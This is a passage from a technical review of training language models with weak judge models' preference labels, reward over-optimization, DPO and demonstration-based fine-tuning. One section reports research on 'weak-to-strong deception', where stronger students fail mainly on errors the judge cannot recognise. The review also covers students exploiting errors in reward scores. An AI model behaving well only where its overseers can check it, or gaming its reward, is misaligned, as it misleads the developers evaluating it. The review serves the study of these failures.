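Here $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among the answers, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, and $p$ is the chance that an answer in the data is relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities in the brackets sets the limit. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm of the amount of data, the data provide no more information for further optimisation, which risks exploiting errors in the score.

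They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and small reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As the number of comparisons, $M$, rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold reward grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which fitted far better than $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. For the smallest model, $\log M$ fitted almost as well. Over that 500-fold increase, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40 percent. In these tests, they selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a student.

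This reduces the advantage of cheap labels. A budget of $1,000 bought about 1,800 times as many verdicts from a small judge as from people, but that multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 1.4. The theory also assumes that the labels are noisy but unbiased measures of true quality. Bias in the judge lowers the ceiling further, so even a moderate bias could cancel the benefit of the extra labels.

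### When the student is much stronger than the judge

Gao and colleagues found no sign that a more capable student finds the flaws in a score faster, though they compared only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger student gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between score and gold reward was nearly identical. In the work on DPO-type methods, smaller students exaggerated simple features such as length more than larger ones did.

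The student can still learn the judge's errors, as in the OpenAI experiments. The similarity between the two models matters as well as their size. Across 12 pairs of models, Goel and colleagues found that students gained more from weak labels on tasks where their own mistakes differed from the supervisor's.

The student may also behave well only where the judge can tell good behaviour from bad. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) call this weak-to-strong deception in *Super(ficial)-alignment*. The main training goal was harmlessness. A weak model learned from 4,000 correctly labelled pairs and then labelled another 4,000 for a stronger student. Some students trained only on those labels, while others also had a conflicting goal. In one version, the training loss pushed the student further towards the harmful answer whenever it already favoured that answer. In the other, the student also learned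 from 4,000 human comparisons about helpfulness.

The conflicting goal turned some of the student's correct verdicts into wrong ones. Yang and colleagues classed a pair as known to a model if a version of that model trained on correct labels gave the right answer a probability of at least 75 percent. The deception score is the share of the newly wrong verdicts that fall on pairs known to the strong model but not to the weak one.

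The scores were around or above 0.2 in all the reward-model experiments, and some exceeded 0.5 when the judge was the smallest GPT-2 model. They rose with a stronger student and fell with a stronger judge. The same pattern appeared in preference tuning, where the student received the judge's choices without probabilities, and in tests with Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters.

The score measures less than its name implies. Even if a conflicting goal spoiled verdicts at random, the score would be above zero, because some of the affected pairs would fall in the region that only the strong model knows. That region also grows as the strong model improves. With the largest GPT-2 model as the judge, Yang and colleagues found that the score grew faster than the region, especially with the explicit push towards harm. They conclude that stronger models are more prone to deceive.

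A simpler explanation is that where the weak model lacks the relevant knowledge, its labels are uncertain or wrong and teach the student little about harmlessness, so a competing goal has the most influence there. This doesn't require the student to detect where the judge is unreliable. It also fits an experiment in which Yang and colleagues kept only the weak model's correct, high-confidence labels. The deception scores did not improve, perhaps because the filter removed the pairs on which the student needed guidance. Yang and colleagues also found similar patterns without a conflicting goal, and acknowledge that wrong labels could explain those.

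Under either explanation, the student's failures are concentrated among the errors the judge can't recognise, so a developer who uses the same judge to evaluate the trained student will overestimate its performance.

### Are human labels any better?

A common reply is that human labels are unreliable too. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and variable between annotators. The evaluation at Tencent supports this. Human evaluators preferred the answers of a student that had become less correct, so human comparisons would also have rewarded its polish. But the same evaluators noticed the decline when asked whether each answer met the request, so the question annotators are asked can matter as much as who they are.

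Careless annotators add noise, which means more labels are needed but does not push the student in a consistent direction. In one test, Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to change 33.6 percent of the gold labels, and the peak gold reward still followed nearly the same curve. Differences in taste among many annotators also partly cancel out, whereas a single judge model applies the same preferences to every label. Human labels lose this advantage if all the annotators share a bias, such as a liking for length, or if they paste the pairs into a chatbot, which leaves the developer paying human rates for a model's labels.

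### Remedies

Mixing human labels into a weak judge's labels reduces the judge's bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose two answers are equally good, and the judge picks the longer one 70 percent of the time, while people pick it 55 percent of the time. With the DPO penalty strength at 0.1, the ideal student multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 4,800 if it learns from the judge, 7 if it learns from people, and 165 if half of the labels come from each. Lee and colleagues also gained nothing from adding AI labels to human ones.

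A small number of human labels may be more useful for checking the judge. The 500 pairs per category that revealed GPT-3.5 Turbo's failure on mathematics would cost roughly $150 to $650 at the prices given earlier. A developer could then use the judge only for tasks it judges well, and an answer key or human labels for the rest.

Combining judges helps if they make different mistakes. Three judges that are each right 65 percent of the time, with independent errors, produce a correct majority 72 percent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 65 percent of the time. Goel and colleagues build their measure of similarity on an older one, error consistency:

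$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of cases in which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. For two judges with 65 percent accuracy, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 54.5 percent. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 80 percent, $k$ is 0.56, and a panel of the two adds little over one judge alone. A few hundred pairs with known labels are enough for a rough estimate of $k$.

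Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges drawn from different model families. In a panel of all eight of their judges, one judge's preference for its own answer would shift that answer's average rank by only 0.15 places. But Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which reduces the benefit of a panel. Aouad and colleagues review earlier papers that found that groups of reward models reduce over-optimization, though one concludes that they do not eliminate it.

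The simplest correction for length is to filter the data. In the conversational part of the Olmo 3 Instruct data, Ettinger and colleagues limited the length difference between the two answers to 100 tokens. The tuned model wrote shorter answers and scored lower on mathematics benchmarks, but their testers almost always preferred it. The model that started with shorter answers was also better after the next stage, reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the 7-billion-parameter version made better use of its fixed space for each answer.

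Another correction changes the loss. Ordinary DPO adds up the change in log-probability over all the tokens of an answer, so a tiny change per token produces a large score difference when the chosen answer is long. Curci and colleagues divided each answer's total by its length. An increase of 0.01 per token then counts the same for 100 tokens as for 400, whereas ordinary DPO would give totals of 1 and 4. Such corrections address only length. In the 2024 work on DPO-type methods, a length penalty changed the balance between win rate and KL divergence but did not reduce over-optimization, and may have made it worse.

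Judges err most on close pairs, so it helps to make the answers in a pair more different. Weighting by confidence works for the same reason. For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues first switched to a newer GPT judge and used stronger models to write the answers, but the average over nine benchmarks was 55.4, compared with 55.5 for their older data. They then made sure every prompt had answers from weaker models and always used the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one, and the average rose to 57.4.

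An intermediate model can reduce failures that the judge can't recognise. Yang and colleagues had the weak model train a mid-sized one, which then labelled data for Mistral 7B. Deception scores were consistently lower than with direct supervision, though still well above zero.

The most dependable remedy for over-optimization is to stop training in time. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping earlier. Aouad and colleagues derive a rule that the allowed KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the data raises the limit by only about 0.7. Finding the right stopping point for a particular student still requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge.

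## What do demonstrations supply that rankings cannot?

Almost every student that did well when trained on a weak model's rankings had learned from demonstrations first. Geng and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which the Allen Institute had trained to imitate answers written by people and by GPT-4o. Lee and colleagues also started from an SFT model. Tao and Li first fine-tuned each student on model-written answers that their tiny judge had chosen. In all these experiments, the weak rankings guided the second stage of training. To find out whether rankings can also replace demonstrations in the first stage, researchers have to apply preference tuning directly to a base model.

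### Preference tuning on a base model

In Tao and Li's test, OPT-1.3B kept about 60 percent of its improvement without SFT, which is mildly encouraging. Adding SFT raised its gold reward by 1.01 points with the weak judge's labels and by 0.86 with human labels, so human labels were not a clearly better substitute for SFT than the judge's.

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, got a much worse result with Mistral 7B, a more capable base model. They used about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo for SFT and pairs from UltraFeedback for DPO. GPT-4 graded the models' answers on two tests. MT-Bench scores answers to a question and a follow-up from 1 to 10, and the original AlpacaEval counts how often a model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model.

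| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then SFT on the best-rated UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

One test question was what position a runner is in after overtaking the second person in a race. The DPO-only model answered correctly, with the same two sentences as the model trained in both stages. It then kept printing the markers that separate conversation turns, because it had not learned to end its turn.

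The DPO loss may explain why rankings teach this format so poorly. Both answers in a pair end with the marker that closes the turn. Suppose a base model gives this marker a probability of 0.001 at the end of a finished answer, and training could raise it to 0.9. The log-probability of each answer would rise by $\log 900$, or 6.8. In SFT, the loss on every demonstration would fall by 6.8, which is a strong push to learn the marker. In DPO, the scores of both answers would rise by $6.8\beta$, so the difference between them and the loss would not change. This cancellation keeps the student from copying flaws that both answers share, but it also keeps the student from learning their common format.

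Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) saw the same kind of failure in *KTO*, where models trained with DPO but without SFT wrote far longer answers, rambled and invented whole conversations. Newer base models still need to learn the format. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) shows a 3-billion-parameter base model from December 2025 treating an instruction as text to be continued.

### Methods that skip the first stage

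Other forms of preference tuning depend less on prior supervised fine-tuning (SFT). KTO, a method from Ethayarajh and colleagues, trains on single answers labelled good or bad instead of pairs. It raises or lowers each answer's probability relative to how far the model has moved overall. With Llama models of 13 and 30 billion parameters, KTO alone did about as well as SFT followed by KTO. On the newer Llama 3 8B, KTO alone won 11.3 percent of comparisons on the length-corrected AlpacaEval, against 10.6 percent with SFT first, but it scored lower on GSM8K, at 57.9 percent against 60.2 percent. Ethayarajh and colleagues think KTO may do well without SFT because it keeps answers at roughly their original length.

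Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, compared four methods on Mistral 7B. When they skipped SFT, DPO and a variant called IPO scored below plain SFT on MT-Bench, while KTO and a method called CPO matched it. But the CPO loss for a pair is

$$-\log \pi(y_w \mid x) \;-\; \log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

and its first term is the SFT loss on the chosen answer. CPO doesn't remove imitation but combines it with the ranking in a single training run. KTO also learns from the text of good answers. The ones Ethayarajh and colleagues used for their Llama models included posts by people on Reddit, and those in UltraFeedback came from a varied pool of models. These results weaken the case for a separate SFT stage, but a student trained only on comparisons between its own first attempts would have no such answers to learn from.

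Saeidi and colleagues also found a drawback to SFT. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Mistral 7B scored between 62.3 and 63.1 percent after preference tuning alone, 60.9 after SFT alone, and between 59.1 and 59.9 after both. Evaluators usually take a model's answer to a multiple-choice question from the probabilities it gives each option, so a model that can't hold a conversation can still do well. Training a base model to imitate 200,000 conversations by GPT-3.5 Turbo teaches it to chat but apparently removes a little of its knowledge.

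A developer can also start preference tuning from a model prompted with instructions and sample exchanges. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, mentions a 2022 project that did this with a 70-billion-parameter model, but does not compare that model with one fine-tuned on demonstrations. The sample exchanges are demonstrations too, though a developer needs only a few.

### Behaviour the model almost never tries

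A judge can only rank answers that some model has written, and training on a student's own answers can't reward an answer the student never writes. Verma (2026) calls this a cold start, where every attempt fails and earns zero reward, so there is nothing to reinforce. Verma's *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, recommends starting with SFT, then giving partial credit if the rewards stay at zero.

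Starting with SFT can help by making successful attempts more common. Suppose a model solves a kind of problem once in 10,000 attempts, and a developer collects eight attempts at each of 1,000 problems. The expected number of successes is 0.8, and there is a 45 percent chance of none. If demonstrations raise the success rate to only 5 percent, the same 8,000 attempts contain about 400 successes, which the developer can then pick out with rankings or automatic checks for further training. The demonstrations don't need to be very good, which fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that students learned to reason at length even from solutions with wrong answers.

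### Facts that neither answer contains

*Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026), a talk about bringing delta learning into Olmo 3, lists data problems that include a model calling itself ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. The likely cause is training answers written by those models. Ranking such answers can't fix the mistake. If one answer says "I am Qwen" and the other says "I am ChatGPT", the right name is missing whichever one the judge prefers. A single demonstration can supply the right name. The same applies to a company's refund policy, a law passed after pretraining, or anything else that neither the student nor the writers of the pairs knew.

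Ranking two poor answers can also leave unclear how much of something is wanted. Geng and colleagues' student model learned from pairs with two and three bold headings that more was better, then wrote 81. A demonstration with four headings would have shown that more were wanted and how many.

### How many demonstrations are enough?

The best-known argument for using few demonstrations is *LIMA* (2023), a paper from a team led by researchers at Meta. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama base model on 1,000 carefully selected prompts and answers, with no preference tuning. People rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 percent of comparisons. The researchers concluded that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it what form its answers should take. Adding 30 example conversations to the 1,000 made the model much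 better at dialogue.

Tunstall and colleagues' experience supports the emphasis on quality. They first trained on all of UltraChat, about 1.5 million conversations. The model got capital letters wrong and began answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. They corrected the capitals, removed unhelpful answers and kept about 200,000 conversations. A model trained to imitate demonstrations picks up every regular pattern in them, so it can learn better form from a thousand clean demonstrations than from a million careless ones.

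Later work has narrowed the claim. In Raghavendra and colleagues' tests, demonstrations alone performed best only up to about 1,000 examples. Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 Think on 2.3 million examples before any preference tuning, because they were teaching it to write long chains of reasoning on mathematics, code and science. A thousand examples can teach a large base model to converse, but that is little evidence of how many it needs to learn a skill that is rare in its pretraining text.

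### One person's style

Most preference data averages the tastes of many people, so it is a poor guide to how one person writes. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, tried to teach a model an individual's style from fewer than ten texts. Their method, DITTO, turns demonstrations into preference pairs:

1. They fine-tune the model briefly on the person's texts.
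2. The model writes several new answers to the same prompts. Each of the person's texts counts as better than every answer from the model, and answers from later versions of the model count as better than those from earlier ones.
3. They train the model on these pairs with DPO, let it write new answers and repeat.

With seven texts and ten new answers to each, one round gives 70 pairs of a person's text and a new answer. Nobody has to judge these pairs because the developer already knows which answer the person wrote.

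The researchers first tested DITTO on 20 writers of emails, blog posts and news articles, using seven texts from each and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral chat model. GPT-4 judged which of two outputs sounded more like the writer. DITTO won an average of 77 percent of its comparisons with other methods, against 65 percent for SFT on the same texts and 59 percent for GPT-4 with the texts in its prompt. The researchers then asked 16 people to write four emails each and compare outputs on new tasks without knowing which method produced them.

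| Method | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
| SFT on the four emails | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the four emails in its prompt | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the person had refined | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with only the task | 27.3% |

Many participants were doctoral students used to prompting language models, and they still did better by showing what they wanted than by describing it.

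To compare demonstrations with rankings, one of the researchers wrote four demonstrations and also ranked 500 pairs of answers from the Mistral chat model. Training the model on the 500 rankings with DPO brought it no closer to the results DITTO got from the four demonstrations. Rankings did help when the pairs came from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations, but matching DITTO would have taken more than 500 of them. Ranking 500 pairs takes over eight hours, even at one minute per pair.

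The comparison rests on one person, who was also a researcher on the project, and on 20 test pairs, which give a margin of error of about 22 points either way. Still, the explanation is convincing. The chat model's emails all sounded alike, so choosing between two of them gave almost no information about how this person writes.

DITTO started from the Mistral chat model, which had already learned to follow instructions, so its results don't show that a handful of demonstrations can replace all other training. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the base version of Mistral on an author's texts, it won only about 10 percent of comparisons with DITTO. Some models trained with DITTO also lost general abilities, and often replied "I have no idea how to write code" when asked to write a program. The researchers avoided this by keeping the personal adjustments in a separate set of parameters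 and switching them off for other tasks.

DITTO beat plain SFT on the same texts by about 12 points on average, which shows that preference tuning gets more out of a demonstration than copying does. A later method, *RLSR* (2025), also compares a model's own answers with demonstrations. It rewards answers for being close in meaning to the demonstration, and it beat SFT on instruction-following tests.

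### When imitation runs out

A student gains little from demonstrations no better than its own answers, and can lose a lot from worse ones. SFT on answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model lowered Tülu-3-8B-SFT's GSM8K score from 76.0 to 70.3 percent, and answers from the 1-billion-parameter version lowered it to 46.4 percent. DPO on the same two models' answers had raised it. Good demonstrations can also stop helping. The Olmo 3 Think team found that more SFT on strong reasoning made their model worse. In the *Zephyr* experiments, a second round of SFT on the best-rated UltraFeedback answers lowered both scores, while DPO on pairs containing those answers raised them.

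The amount of SFT affects how well preference tuning works afterwards. Tunstall and colleagues got their best model from one pass of SFT on the demonstrations followed by three passes of DPO. After more than one pass of SFT, longer DPO training made the model worse.

The better model after SFT can also turn out worse after further training. Geng and Lambert describe two SFT models, A and B. B was better before DPO, but A was much better after it. They give no scores and don't explain why this happened. One possible reason follows from the reweighting formula. Suppose answers earn rewards of 1, 2 or 3, and β is 0.5.

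| | SFT model A | SFT model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with reward 1 | 70% | 0% |
| Answers with reward 2 | 0% | 99% |
| Answers with reward 3 | 30% | 1% |
| Average reward after SFT | 1.60 | 2.01 |
| Answers with reward 3 after ideal tuning | 96% | 7% |
| Average reward after ideal tuning | 2.92 | 2.07 |

Model B is reliably decent, so tuning has few excellent answers to reinforce. Model A is erratic, but it already writes excellent answers often enough for tuning to make them the norm. If something like this happened to Geng and Lambert's models, the first stage should aim to make good answers possible, and the second should make them common. A developer would then have to choose between SFT models by tuning each one and testing the results.

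That is difficult in a large project. Geng and Lambert point out that researchers study preference tuning by itself, but in practice it is one part of a pipeline whose parts all change at the same time. A team that works only on SFT and is judged by its own scores would have handed over model B.

### Who writes the demonstrations now?

Much of the text that models imitate now comes from other models. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote Zephyr's demonstrations, and GPT-4o wrote many of Tülu 3's. Verma's book includes a chapter on turning records of Claude's work into training data for a web-browsing agent. For ordinary conversation, school mathematics and much programming, a stronger model can supply the format and the rare behaviour for a cent or less per example. Human-written demonstrations are therefore hard to justify for these tasks, whether or not a weak judge ranks answers afterwards.

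Developers still pay people to demonstrate work that no available model does well enough to copy. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. At that rate, a spreadsheet that takes a day costs over $1,000, which would buy 2.8 million verdicts from a small judge model. But the judge probably couldn't distinguish a sound financial model from one that only looks sound, and pairs of poor spreadsheets wouldn't show the student model what a banker expects in a good one.
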